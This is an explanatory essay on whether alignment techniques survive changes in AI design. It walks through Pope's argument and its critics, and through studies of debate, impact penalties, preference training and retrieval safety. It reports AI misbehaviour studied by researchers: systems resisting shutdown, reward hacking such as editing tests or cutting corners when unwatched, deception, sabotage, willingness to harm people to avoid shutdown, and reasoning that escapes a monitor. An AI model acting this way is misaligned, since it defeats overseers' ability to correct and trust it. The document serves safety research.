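All these estimates measure the value of changes, but they don't separate recombinations from other changes. *CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) counts recombinations, though it doesn't measure their value. Two annotators with doctorates in science labelled 580 abstracts of AI papers, which Sternlicht and Hope used to train a language model. The model then extracted 28,164 recombinations of two kinds from abstracts published between 2019 and 2024. A blend joins concepts into one method, as when a team combined deep learning with archaeological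 knowledge to date ancient bronzes. In an inspiration, an idea from one field suggests a solution in another, as when a team based its method for exploring an area with robots on the way dogs herd sheep.

| | Total | Between disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Blends | 18,586 | 1,792 (9.6%) |
| Inspirations | 9,578 | 5,182 (54.1%) |
| All | 28,164 | 6,974 (24.8%) |

Researchers mostly combined methods from within their own discipline and looked to other disciplines for inspiration. Diffusion models, which originated in physics, are among the quarter of combinations that crossed disciplines. Robotics researchers often borrowed from zoology, and computer vision researchers took more from language research than they contributed to it.

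Dividing the 28,164 entries by the number of AI papers would not give recombination's share of progress, because the collection includes only recombinations that an abstract states openly, and at most the most prominent one in each. A method may consist entirely of old parts even if its abstract doesn't mention a combination. Some entries also overstate recombination's role, since "inspired by" may describe a loose analogy that contributed little. The extraction makes mistakes too. Another language model judged 2,000 of the entries and accepted about 81% of them, though most of the errors were minor.

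The larger problem is that every entry counts equally, whether the method changed the field or nobody ever used it. If we weighted papers by compute-equivalent gain, the 2017 transformer paper would outweigh thousands of others, but it appeared two years before the collection starts. If we included it, the weighted total could favour either recombination or new paradigms, depending largely on whether we counted the transformer as new.

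## The argument that safety techniques will carry over

Whether or not the transformer counts as new, most advances in machine learning are much smaller, and safety researchers hope that their techniques will survive them. Quintin Pope turned this hope into an argument in two posts of 2023. Both are about alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One is *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. The other, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, won first prize in an essay contest that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy held. Taken together, they contain three premises and a conclusion:

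1. Past advances fitted into the existing ways of building and aligning AI systems.
2. Where an advance did interfere with an alignment technique, ordinary engineering could fix the problem.
3. Future advances will resemble past ones.
4. So current alignment techniques will mostly carry over to future systems.

The conclusion is only a matter of probability, and Pope put the chance of "doom" from AI at about 5%.

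In support of the first premise, *My Objections* lists eleven "scary seeming" methods that researchers had tried, such as networks that edit their own weights and self-improving learned optimizers (networks that train other networks). Most of these don't work very well, and Pope argues that the ones that do usually combine easily with alignment techniques. The last method on the list, which mixes reinforcement learning with a model that rewrites its own future training data, is Constitutional AI, an alignment technique.

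Pope illustrates the second premise with a learned optimizer. If developers had trained one for supervised learning, they might need to train it further before it worked well with RLHF, because it would have to handle a different kind of gradient. This extra work wouldn't make RLHF useless.

### Eight techniques and eleven advances

Pope made the claim more specific in the evolution essay by naming eight alignment techniques:

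- RLHF
- Constitutional AI
- instruction prompt tuning, which learns a short string of numbers to put before each prompt and leaves the model's weights alone
- tests of a model's behaviour that another language model writes
- pretraining that already takes human preferences into account
- a method that looks for a model's yes-or-no beliefs in its internal activity, without labelled answers
- supervision of each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer
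- fine-tuning on instructions and answers that a language model wrote

The essay also names eleven recent advances, which we can sort by what they change:

| What changes | Advances |
|---|---|
| Use of data and computation | Chinchilla's balance of model size and text; several passes over high-quality text; better-tuned settings |
| Objective | A brief extra round of training that includes filling in blanks, for 0.1% more computation |
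| Optimizer | Lion, a possible improvement on Adam; 1-bit Adam, which shrinks the messages that GPUs exchange |
| Use of hardware | Training spread over many GPUs with little memory; transformers that run on 8-bit numbers |
| Architecture | Layer normalization for queries and keys; RETRO, which looks up passages in a large text collection; Hyena, a replacement for attention meant to be cheaper on long texts |

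Pope expected no "catastrophic interference" in any of the 88 pairings of eight alignment techniques with eleven advances. He did expect some interference. For example, switching from an ordinary transformer to RETRO would probably change which settings work best for RLHF. Anyone analysing the model would also have to keep track of the lookup system, but they could adapt their methods without starting again. Pope added that the researchers behind these advances had made no effort to keep alignment techniques working, so a little effort should reduce the interference further.

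Pope made one major exception, for techniques that rely on the details of a network's internal structure. Convolutional networks and transformers need different interpretability methods, which made him more sceptical of interpretability as a way to align AI. He still valued it as a way to learn how training shapes networks. A footnote in another version of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, gives the example of attention heads that copy a person's name to the right place in a sentence. When researchers disabled these heads, other heads did the copying instead.

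The exception may cover part of Pope's own list. The method that looks for a model's beliefs works on internal activity, so the eleven pairs that include it are less likely to carry over than the rest. But the method needs only some set of internal numbers, not a particular kind of attention head, so it might still work after a change of architecture that broke a more detailed analysis.

Pope had not tested the 88 pairs. He proposed that researchers pick a technique and an advance at random, apply the advance, and measure whether the technique becomes less effective. This is a good proposal, partly because random choice stops people from testing only the pairs they expect to pass. But supporting a claim about every pair would take many tests. If four of the 88 failed badly, 20 random tests would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and 40 tests would have a 92% chance.

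Until someone runs such tests, the history behind the list supports the argument less than a reader might expect from the list's length. Going by the dates of the papers Pope links to, the advance came after the technique in only 36 of the 88 pairs, and RLHF accounts for eleven of those. In the other pairs, the technique's inventors could already have known about the advance, so the technique's success wouldn't show that techniques survive later changes.

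### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the techniques to fail

Yudkowsky gave the opposing view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that training corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. If a model has learned that 7 × 8 is 54, it will make mistakes that training can correct. But a model that has learned to seek approval, with no regard for honesty, may give the same answers as an honest one in every case its developers can check, so training has nothing to correct. Yudkowsky concludes that once capabilities begin to generalize far beyond the training examples, they will generalize further than alignment does.

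*AGI Ruin* also argues that developers must teach alignment in settings where mistakes are harmless, then rely on it where a mistake could be fatal and they would not get a second try. Yudkowsky expected that rapid gains in AI ability would break many of the conditions for alignment at about the same time.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, named this the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow goals given in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes good at thinking about domains far outside its training, such as biotechnology. It still doesn't fool itself about bad news, because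 accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But it no longer lets people shut it down, because it now recognizes that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals.

Soares argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training keeps pushing it towards general competence. He sees no similarly strong push towards human goals. On his view, a system can become generally competent without rewriting its own code, just as humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

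Human evolution is also Soares's main example of alignment failing. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and those apes evolved hunger and a desire for sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

In his essay, Pope mainly argues against this comparison. Evolution acts slowly on genes, while each brain learns quickly within one lifetime, and for most of prehistory nearly all of that learning died with its owner. Culture then allowed people to pass on what they learned, which produced a huge gain because so much had been lost before. AI developers have no similar gain waiting, because they already pass on what one generation of systems learned to the next. Pope also argues that people today are new brains that learned from different experiences,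 not ancient humans placed in a new environment, so their behaviour doesn't show what happens when a trained AI system meets unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of scientific progress is incomplete. People need to pass on ideas, but they also need to pick out the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. An AI system that could do this in every field might go far beyond what people had taught it. Its discoveries would also give it options that never came up in training, just as the invention of contraception gave humans an option that wasn't there while they were evolving.

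Even if Pope is right about evolution, he has removed only one reason to expect a sharp left turn. Soares's claim that training favours competence over any particular goal doesn't depend on the evidence from evolution, and premise 3 still needs separate support.

### The size of the listed advances

None of the eleven advances is a landmark. The most important was probably Chinchilla, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its gain was far smaller than the transformer's. Only RETRO and Hyena add or replace a major part of the architecture, and they account for 16 of the 88 pairs. The fact that RLHF still works with 8-bit arithmetic is little evidence about whether it would work after another advance as large as the transformer.

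Pope answers that small advances were the right sample for his question, which was about a future in which AI systems do AI research much as people do, only faster. Most human research produces small improvements, so that future would contain many of them.

But many small advances can add up to a large risk. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of breaking a given technique, independently of the others. The technique would survive eleven advances about 90% of the time, but a hundred only about 37% of the time. So a technique that has survived eleven advances could still be likely to break over a hundred. Engineers could repair most of the damage if they noticed it in time, but faster research would leave them less time.

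RLHF is better evidence for Pope's argument than his own list. It carried over from simulated robots and Atari games to GPT-3, a far larger change of system than any in the table.

### Why old parts don't guarantee that old methods work

The argument needs premise 2. A simple counterexample shows that old safety methods can fail on new systems even when those systems consist of old parts.

A transformer that has learned to write out its working might calculate 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A monitor reads each line. At every step, the model turns its final vector into a word, which becomes part of its next input. If the developers changed only this link, so that the vector went straight back in without becoming a word, and retrained the model, it would write only when it was ready to answer.

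The developers have kept the transformer, the optimizer, the training problems and the automatic checks. Recurrent networks have passed a vector from one step to the next for decades. Yet monitoring no longer works, because the monitor now receives only "408". A test of whether the model gets its sums right works as well as before. One counterexample doesn't show how often this happens.

### Two senses of "capability advance"

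A commenter on the evolution essay objected that Pope and Yudkowsky mean different things by a capability advance. Pope's examples are changes in design, while Yudkowsky is concerned with changes in behaviour, such as becoming able to translate accurately between English and French. GPT-3's behaviour changed without much change in design. Switching the optimizer from Adam to Lion, by contrast, is a design change that may leave a model able to do exactly what it did before.

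The sharp left turn is a change in how a model behaves. If RLHF worked with all eleven of Pope's advances, we would know that it works with new optimizers and new hardware, but much less about whether it still works on a model that has just become able to deceive its testers. The evidence would still be relevant, because a design change such as Chinchilla's also makes models more capable, so RLHF has to keep working despite a modest change in behaviour. The commenter agreed that the abilities that had emerged so far had not conflicted with alignment techniques. Another commenter defended Pope by saying that this part of the essay was about AI systems doing research, not about the sharp left turn.

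Design changes also differ in how much they affect a model's goals. Pope describes architecture as "values neutral" in a way that data is not, and he expects the choice between the optimizers Adam and Lion to make little difference to how nice a model is. He therefore considers it riskier for AI systems to keep refining their own training data than to invent new architectures. He thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations. But if Jack Morris is right that each major advance came from a new source of data, those advances depended on changes in data, which Pope trusts less than changes in architecture.

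New abilities can also bring new ways to do harm. In a discussion of *My Objections*, one critic asked Pope to imagine a language model that learns to design proteins, and asked whether the techniques that keep a chatbot from offending its users would also keep this "biologist-bot" from accidentally killing patients.

Pope answered that it depends on whether we mean RLHF as a general method or the RLHF that the chatbot has already had. Developers can apply the general method again to the protein designs, provided they can train a model to predict which designs people prefer. Whether the effects of the earlier training carry over depends on how well the model connects words with proteins. A model that plans its designs in words, and describes them correctly, will carry its trained restraint into biology. If its words don't match its designs, the restraint won't carry over, but the model also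 can't use its skill at planning in words to design better proteins.

This is a good reply to the fear that RLHF would stop working, but it is weaker on accidents, because a model can describe its plan correctly without knowing that the protein damages the liver. The people who compare designs may not know either, since recognising a dangerous protein, unlike recognising an insult, may take laboratory tests or a clinical trial. The RLHF algorithm would then still run, but the human judgements it needs would become slow, expensive or wrong.

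### Mowshowitz's response and the step to the future

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a newsletter on AI, disputed the third premise in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He noted that Pope's examples all came from systems of similar ability. He called the techniques' success "not zero evidence", since they could have failed, which would have been bad news. But he and others expected failure only at higher levels of ability, for reasons that Pope's examples didn't address. He also thought current alignment was porous and imprecise, which is tolerable in today's systems but would be frightening in much more capable ones.

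Bayes' rule shows why the same record leaves the two sides so far apart. Compare the hypothesis that the techniques will last with the hypothesis that they work up to some level of ability and then fail:

$$\frac{P(\text{last}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{fail later}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{last})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{fail later})}\times\frac{P(\text{last})}{P(\text{fail later})}$$

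If both hypotheses gave a 95% chance of success with the models of 2023, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the successes don't change the odds. But they are strong evidence against a more extreme view, that alignment is so fragile that almost any advance breaks it.

This is a problem for the pessimists too, because their theory predicts success until it is too late, and those successes can't support it either. Soares admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until the danger arrives, which he calls an inconvenient property of his view. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his picture, or if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. The second test is hard to use because he couldn't say in advance what those thresholds were.

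Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread him. He said the passage on the 88 pairs addressed only whether AI systems that do AI research would cause misalignment by doing so, and wasn't a general argument that alignment is easy. He added that progress could be very fast without being a sharp left turn, because a sharp left turn also requires alignment to break. Mowshowitz accepted that he had read the passage too broadly, but wondered why Pope would go through so many techniques and advances if not to support a prediction.

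Pope's defence works for the evolution essay but not for *My Objections*, where he says he expects future advances to follow the pattern of past ones and not to break existing techniques completely. This is the general form of premise 3, and Mowshowitz's objection applies to it.

Another argument is that a safety technique only has to carry over from one model to the next, not from today's models straight to a superintelligence, because developers release models in steps and can adjust their techniques at each one. This is plausible if danger grows about as smoothly as ability. It is less reassuring if a small gain in ability lets a model do something decisive for the first time, such as behave well in every test and differently afterwards, because the developers might not find out that their technique had failed.

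### Wentworth's principles

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects methods to change, so in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022) he recommends looking for ideas that are simple and general enough to outlast the techniques built on them. His example is a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which links each symmetry of the laws of physics to a quantity that never changes. Energy, for instance, is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. Noether's proof was for classical physics and didn't apply to quantum mechanics, but the principle still held and helped physicists find the new theory by narrowing down the possible laws.

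Wentworth's example from AI is the team of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher. The team did impressive work on networks that process images. Wentworth says it had to restart "from roughly square zero" when transformers took over, though he allows that some skills probably transferred. He advised researchers like Olah to at least look for tools that work on both kinds of network.

Wentworth expected the next paradigm in less than five years, and pointed to the moves from image classifiers to image generators and then to language models. He used "paradigm" more loosely than Kuhn, to mean something closer to a change in which systems are popular. Reasoning models arrived within those five years and changed how researchers worked, but they kept the transformer, so Olah's team didn't have to change architecture again.

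Wentworth and Pope agree about interpretability, the one family of techniques that Pope excluded from his prediction. They differ more over how much the other techniques are tied to current systems. RLHF rests on a principle more general than any algorithm, which is that people can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't specify in advance. That held for a robot's backflip and for a chatbot's answer, although OpenAI changed the network and the learning algorithm in between. It could well hold for whatever replaces the transformer, as long as people can still tell good outputs from bad ones.

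## Feedback training and behavioural tests when designs changed

Safety researchers have already seen one large change in the kind of system they study. Between 2016 and 2018, many of them expected powerful AI to come from agents like AlphaGo, which learn by trial and error in games and simulations, but it came from language models instead. Jan Leike, who helped develop RLHF, recalled in 2023 that game-trained agents might have become very capable without understanding language or what people care about. What happened to the safety proposals from those years is a harder test of Pope's argument than the small advances he lists.

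### From cleaning robots to language models

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their main example. They wrote mostly about reinforcement learning agents but expected similar problems in other systems. Each of the five has a counterpart in language models.

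| Problem | Cleaning robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because this is quicker | Emails the wrong person while completing a task |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | Changes the tests so that a faulty program passes |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask the owner about every object it might throw away | Writes more code than people can check |
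| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Tries out a risky command on a working computer |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Refuses a request in a chat but not when it has documents to summarise |

A problem can survive a change of design even if the proposed solutions don't. Jon Gauthier, then a doctoral student at MIT, warned of this in 2018. He compared safety researchers to the city planners of 1890s New York, which had more than 100,000 horses and a serious manure problem. The car made manure removal irrelevant and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the age of horses could have prepared for. Gauthier thought most of the basic features of machine learning would probably be obsolete within decades, including reinforcement learning and gradient descent, and much safety work depended on them. (By "paradigm" he meant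 a set of tools and procedures, which is looser than Kuhn's sense.)

Impact penalties fit Gauthier's warning best. Nobody can list every object a robot shouldn't break, so Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. The simplest penalty, on any difference from the starting state, would make the robot resist changes that people made. Penalising only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

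Later versions penalised lost options. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), which penalises an agent for making some states harder to reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues then proposed attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalised reward as

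$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ measures how well the agent could achieve extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $a_0$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a box blocks the robot's way. The robot can push the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or take a detour that pushes the box aside but reduces the robot's reward by 2 points. The extra goals are to put the box back and to reach the door, with values of 6 and 4 if the robot waits. Trapping the box changes these to 0 and 5, for a penalty of $\lambda(6+1)/10=0.7\lambda$. The detour changes them to 5 and 5, for a penalty of $0.2\lambda$. The detour's penalty is $0.5\lambda$ smaller, so the robot takes the detour if $0.5\lambda$ is more than 2, which means $\lambda$ is more than 4.

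Penalties like this worked in small grid-based games. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that they remain limited to simple environments, because they require observing the full state of the world, which an agent in an open-ended environment can't do. Overman and Bayati adapt the idea to language models by replacing the extra goals with scores from several weaker overseers.

Otherwise, researchers have mostly moved from penalising side effects in training to testing for them, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the model did something the user hadn't authorised, such as changing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful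 success" when a model finishes a task but causes unintended damage, and points out that users may miss the damage because the task itself went well.

Debate carried over better. *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposes having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems learn by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. Language models couldn't yet argue well, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

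Later researchers could run debates in words. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) revised the theory of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The original version might require the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps, so they designed debates in which a polynomial number is enough.

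Debate is still a research programme. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) uses it to outline an argument that an AI system working as a researcher inside a company would not sabotage its work. The argument requires, among other things, that success in debate implies honesty, and the paper lists the problems researchers must still solve to make it compelling. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) disputes the method itself, arguing that cognitive biases compromise it.

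Gauthier was right about impact penalties but less right about the field as a whole. Reinforcement learning and gradient descent are still in use, and specifying rewards became more important when developers began training language models with reinforcement learning. RLHF, from the same years, became standard. RLHF and debate needed only outputs that somebody could judge, while impact penalties needed a full description of the agent's environment, which language models don't have.

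### Old tests on new systems

Behavioural tests need even less, so they can run on any architecture once someone converts them into a form the system can read. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, presents small games in which the agent sees a reward while a hidden score measures what the testers want. In one game, the agent traps a box if it takes the short route. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that this route earns a reward of 45 and the detour 43, but the hidden score takes off 10 for trapping the box. Both agents tested in the 2017 paper learned to earn the visible reward and failed the games of this kind, as expected, since neither had a mechanism for handling them.

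*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. In one game, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the hidden score always counts the shortcut as unsafe. GPT-5-mini had an average reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, so the older test found a weakness of earlier systems in a language model too.

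In another game, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't try to prevent this. The model Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41.3, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the item up. The agents of 2017 had no prior ideas about what a letter on a map might mean, so the test's designers had no reason to rule out this mistake.

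Low scores can be misleading too. Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell the models what the games were for. When they told a related Qwen model to complete laps in a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so part of its earlier failure came from not knowing the task. It still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48 without being told.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on four of the games with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion weights learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned them a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. This gap between reward and hidden score hadn't existed before training.

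Every behavioural test has a deeper limit. As Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023, while people are watching, a system that only pretends to want to help looks exactly like one that does. Newer models also notice more often when they are being tested.

### Preference training on diffusion models

When a model's design changes, a technique may work as it is, work after retuning, or fail. Preference training needed retuning when researchers moved it from ordinary language models to diffusion models.

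The version they moved was mostly direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does without a separate reward model. RLHF's best possible policy is $\pi^*\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, which we can solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

The last term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it disappears when we subtract their rewards. Putting the difference into Bradley and Terry's formula gives a loss that needs only the model's own probabilities:

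$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

An ordinary language model gives these probabilities directly. If "New" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "York" has 0.9 after it, "New York" has a probability of 0.45. A diffusion model for images has no such simple formula, because a vast number of noisy paths lead to the same picture.

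Researchers found two ways around this in 2023. Kevin Black and colleagues treated each denoising step as an action, since a single step does have a known probability, and trained the model with policy gradients. Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO by replacing the probability of a picture with the error in predicting its noise. The training reduces this error more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. They used 851,000 human comparisons to train a version of Stable Diffusion, and people preferred the new model's pictures to the original's.

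*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the existing methods tend to settle on an average of what people like. It reports better results with an objective that avoids this.

Diffusion models for text have a similar problem because they can fill in words in any order. Suppose one fills in "York" first, with a probability of 0.4, and then "New", with a probability of 0.95. That order gives 0.38, whereas filling in "New" first gives 0.45. If the model picks an order at random, the true probability is the average, 0.415. A hundred words have about $10^{158}$ orders, which is too many to compute, so researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities over a few random orders, which gives a lower bound. In our example, averaging the logarithms over both orders gives −0.883, slightly below the true $\log 0.415=-0.879$.

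Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, used a bound of this kind to train the diffusion language model LLaDA on single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one set of prompts and 62.3% on another, where 50% would mean no improvement. The trained model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed the same or rose. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (2025) instead divides the preference objective among the steps of generation.

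These results support Pope's second premise, that ordinary engineering can fix the interference. The way a model generates its output changed completely, yet researchers could keep the human judgements and most of the mathematics. But the researchers measured whether people or an AI judge liked the outputs better, so they didn't show that preference training makes a diffusion model refuse dangerous requests as reliably as an ordinary model.

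### Retrieval and earlier safety training

Pope expected that RLHF would need little more than new settings to work with RETRO. Most systems that look up text now use a simpler method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Studies of RAG therefore show whether the effects of earlier safety training survive a small change to the system around the model, but not whether RLHF would work on RETRO.

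In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 language models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Another model judged the responses. Eight models gave markedly more unsafe responses with the passages. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for six models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
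| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr (safety training removed) | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe responses more likely, but in 94.7% of cases none of the five passages contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time with safe documents and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. Its overall rate was therefore $0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%\approx9.2\%$, and 82% of its unsafe responses came with safe documents. In one case, a model used a document about how to counter climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. Models also added their own knowledge when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks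 too different from the requests in safety training.

A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), supports only part of this. It tested five small models and controlled which documents each one received. All five gave the most unsafe responses when a document contained the harmful answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe but had little effect on the other four. Irrelevant documents made every model safer than it was with no documents, so longer prompts alone don't explain the problem.

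That last result also shows how a safety score can change its meaning. With irrelevant documents, models more often refused because they couldn't find the answer, and less often because the request was harmful. We can separate the two causes:

$$P(\text{unsafe response})=P(\text{able to answer})\times P(\text{answers}\mid\text{able})$$

A model that can find a harmful answer half the time, and gives it in 20% of those cases, has an unsafe rate of 10%. So does a model that can always find the answer and gives it 10% of the time. If an upgrade lets the first model find every answer, its unsafe rate doubles, even though it is no more likely to give an answer it has found. Gemma-7B may resemble the first model. It looked safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions and answered only 42.5% of them correctly, while every other model answered at least 63% correctly.

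The choice of judge also affects the results. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three AI judges. On questions about fraud, two of them rated about 15% of the responses unsafe, while the third rated 0.2% unsafe.

Retrieval left Claude's safety training almost intact but weakened that of most other models, so the effect depends on how developers trained each model. Further training can repair some of the damage. Qiusi Zhan and colleagues used a reward for both safety and usefulness to train models that search for information. This cut harmful outputs by more than 70% without making answers to ordinary questions worse. An and colleagues found that prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour worked less well on models with retrieval, so old tests needed replacing too.

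### Reasoning training and earlier safety training

Training a model to reason changes its weights, so it can weaken earlier safety training more directly than retrieval does. Other kinds of training can also weaken it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained the chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat a little further on ordinary, harmless instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

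*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models that had no additional safety training were less safe than the models they were built from. It reports that harmless training in mathematics or programming can lead a model to use its reasoning to justify ignoring its earlier restrictions, and that adding a small amount of reasoning about safety to the training largely prevents this.

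Some comparisons make safety training look more fragile than it is. Many open reasoning models are small models trained to imitate a larger one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but no such training is documented for the small models trained to imitate R1. If one of those small models answers a dangerous question, this may only show that it had no safety training as a reasoning model.

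Developers can retrain reasoning models for safety in several ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models to imitate examples in which reasoning about a harmful request ends in a clear refusal. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models safer than imitation did in nearly every category of risk. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers steer a model towards refusing and then train it on its own safe reasoning, so that it loses less of its problem-solving ability.

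Tiansheng Huang and colleagues called this loss from retuning the "safety tax" in 2025, after finding that safety training made reasoning models safer but worse at reasoning. The newer methods try to reduce it. If the loss stays large for a future design, developers competing on ability may do less safety training, even though it works.

The behaviour of the largest reasoning models worsened before it improved. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, writes that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning often deceived people or cheated on programming tests. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke it and a second AI that judges the result. By this measure its models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Leike credits simple changes, such as new training examples and prompts aimed at a particular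 fault. The rate of one such fault, a willingness to harm people to avoid being shut down, fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an experiment at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat in real programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. RLHF with more varied prompts was more effective. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* treats this kind of spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour as one of the main alignment problems developers have faced in practice.

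Developers could therefore retune RLHF for agents, but only if they already knew that testing in chats wasn't enough. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Leike's optimism also depends on people being able to read and understand what models produce, as they still can today. If a model writes a program too complicated for its raters to check, they may reward it despite a hidden mistake, and the model may learn to avoid only the mistakes that people would find.

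## Interpretability and readable reasoning when designs changed

Pope made an exception for techniques that rely on the details of a network's internals, as much of interpretability does. Researchers have since tried interpretability methods on several other designs. Many of the methods still worked, but they usually had to figure out again what each new kind of network was doing.

### From image circuits to transformers

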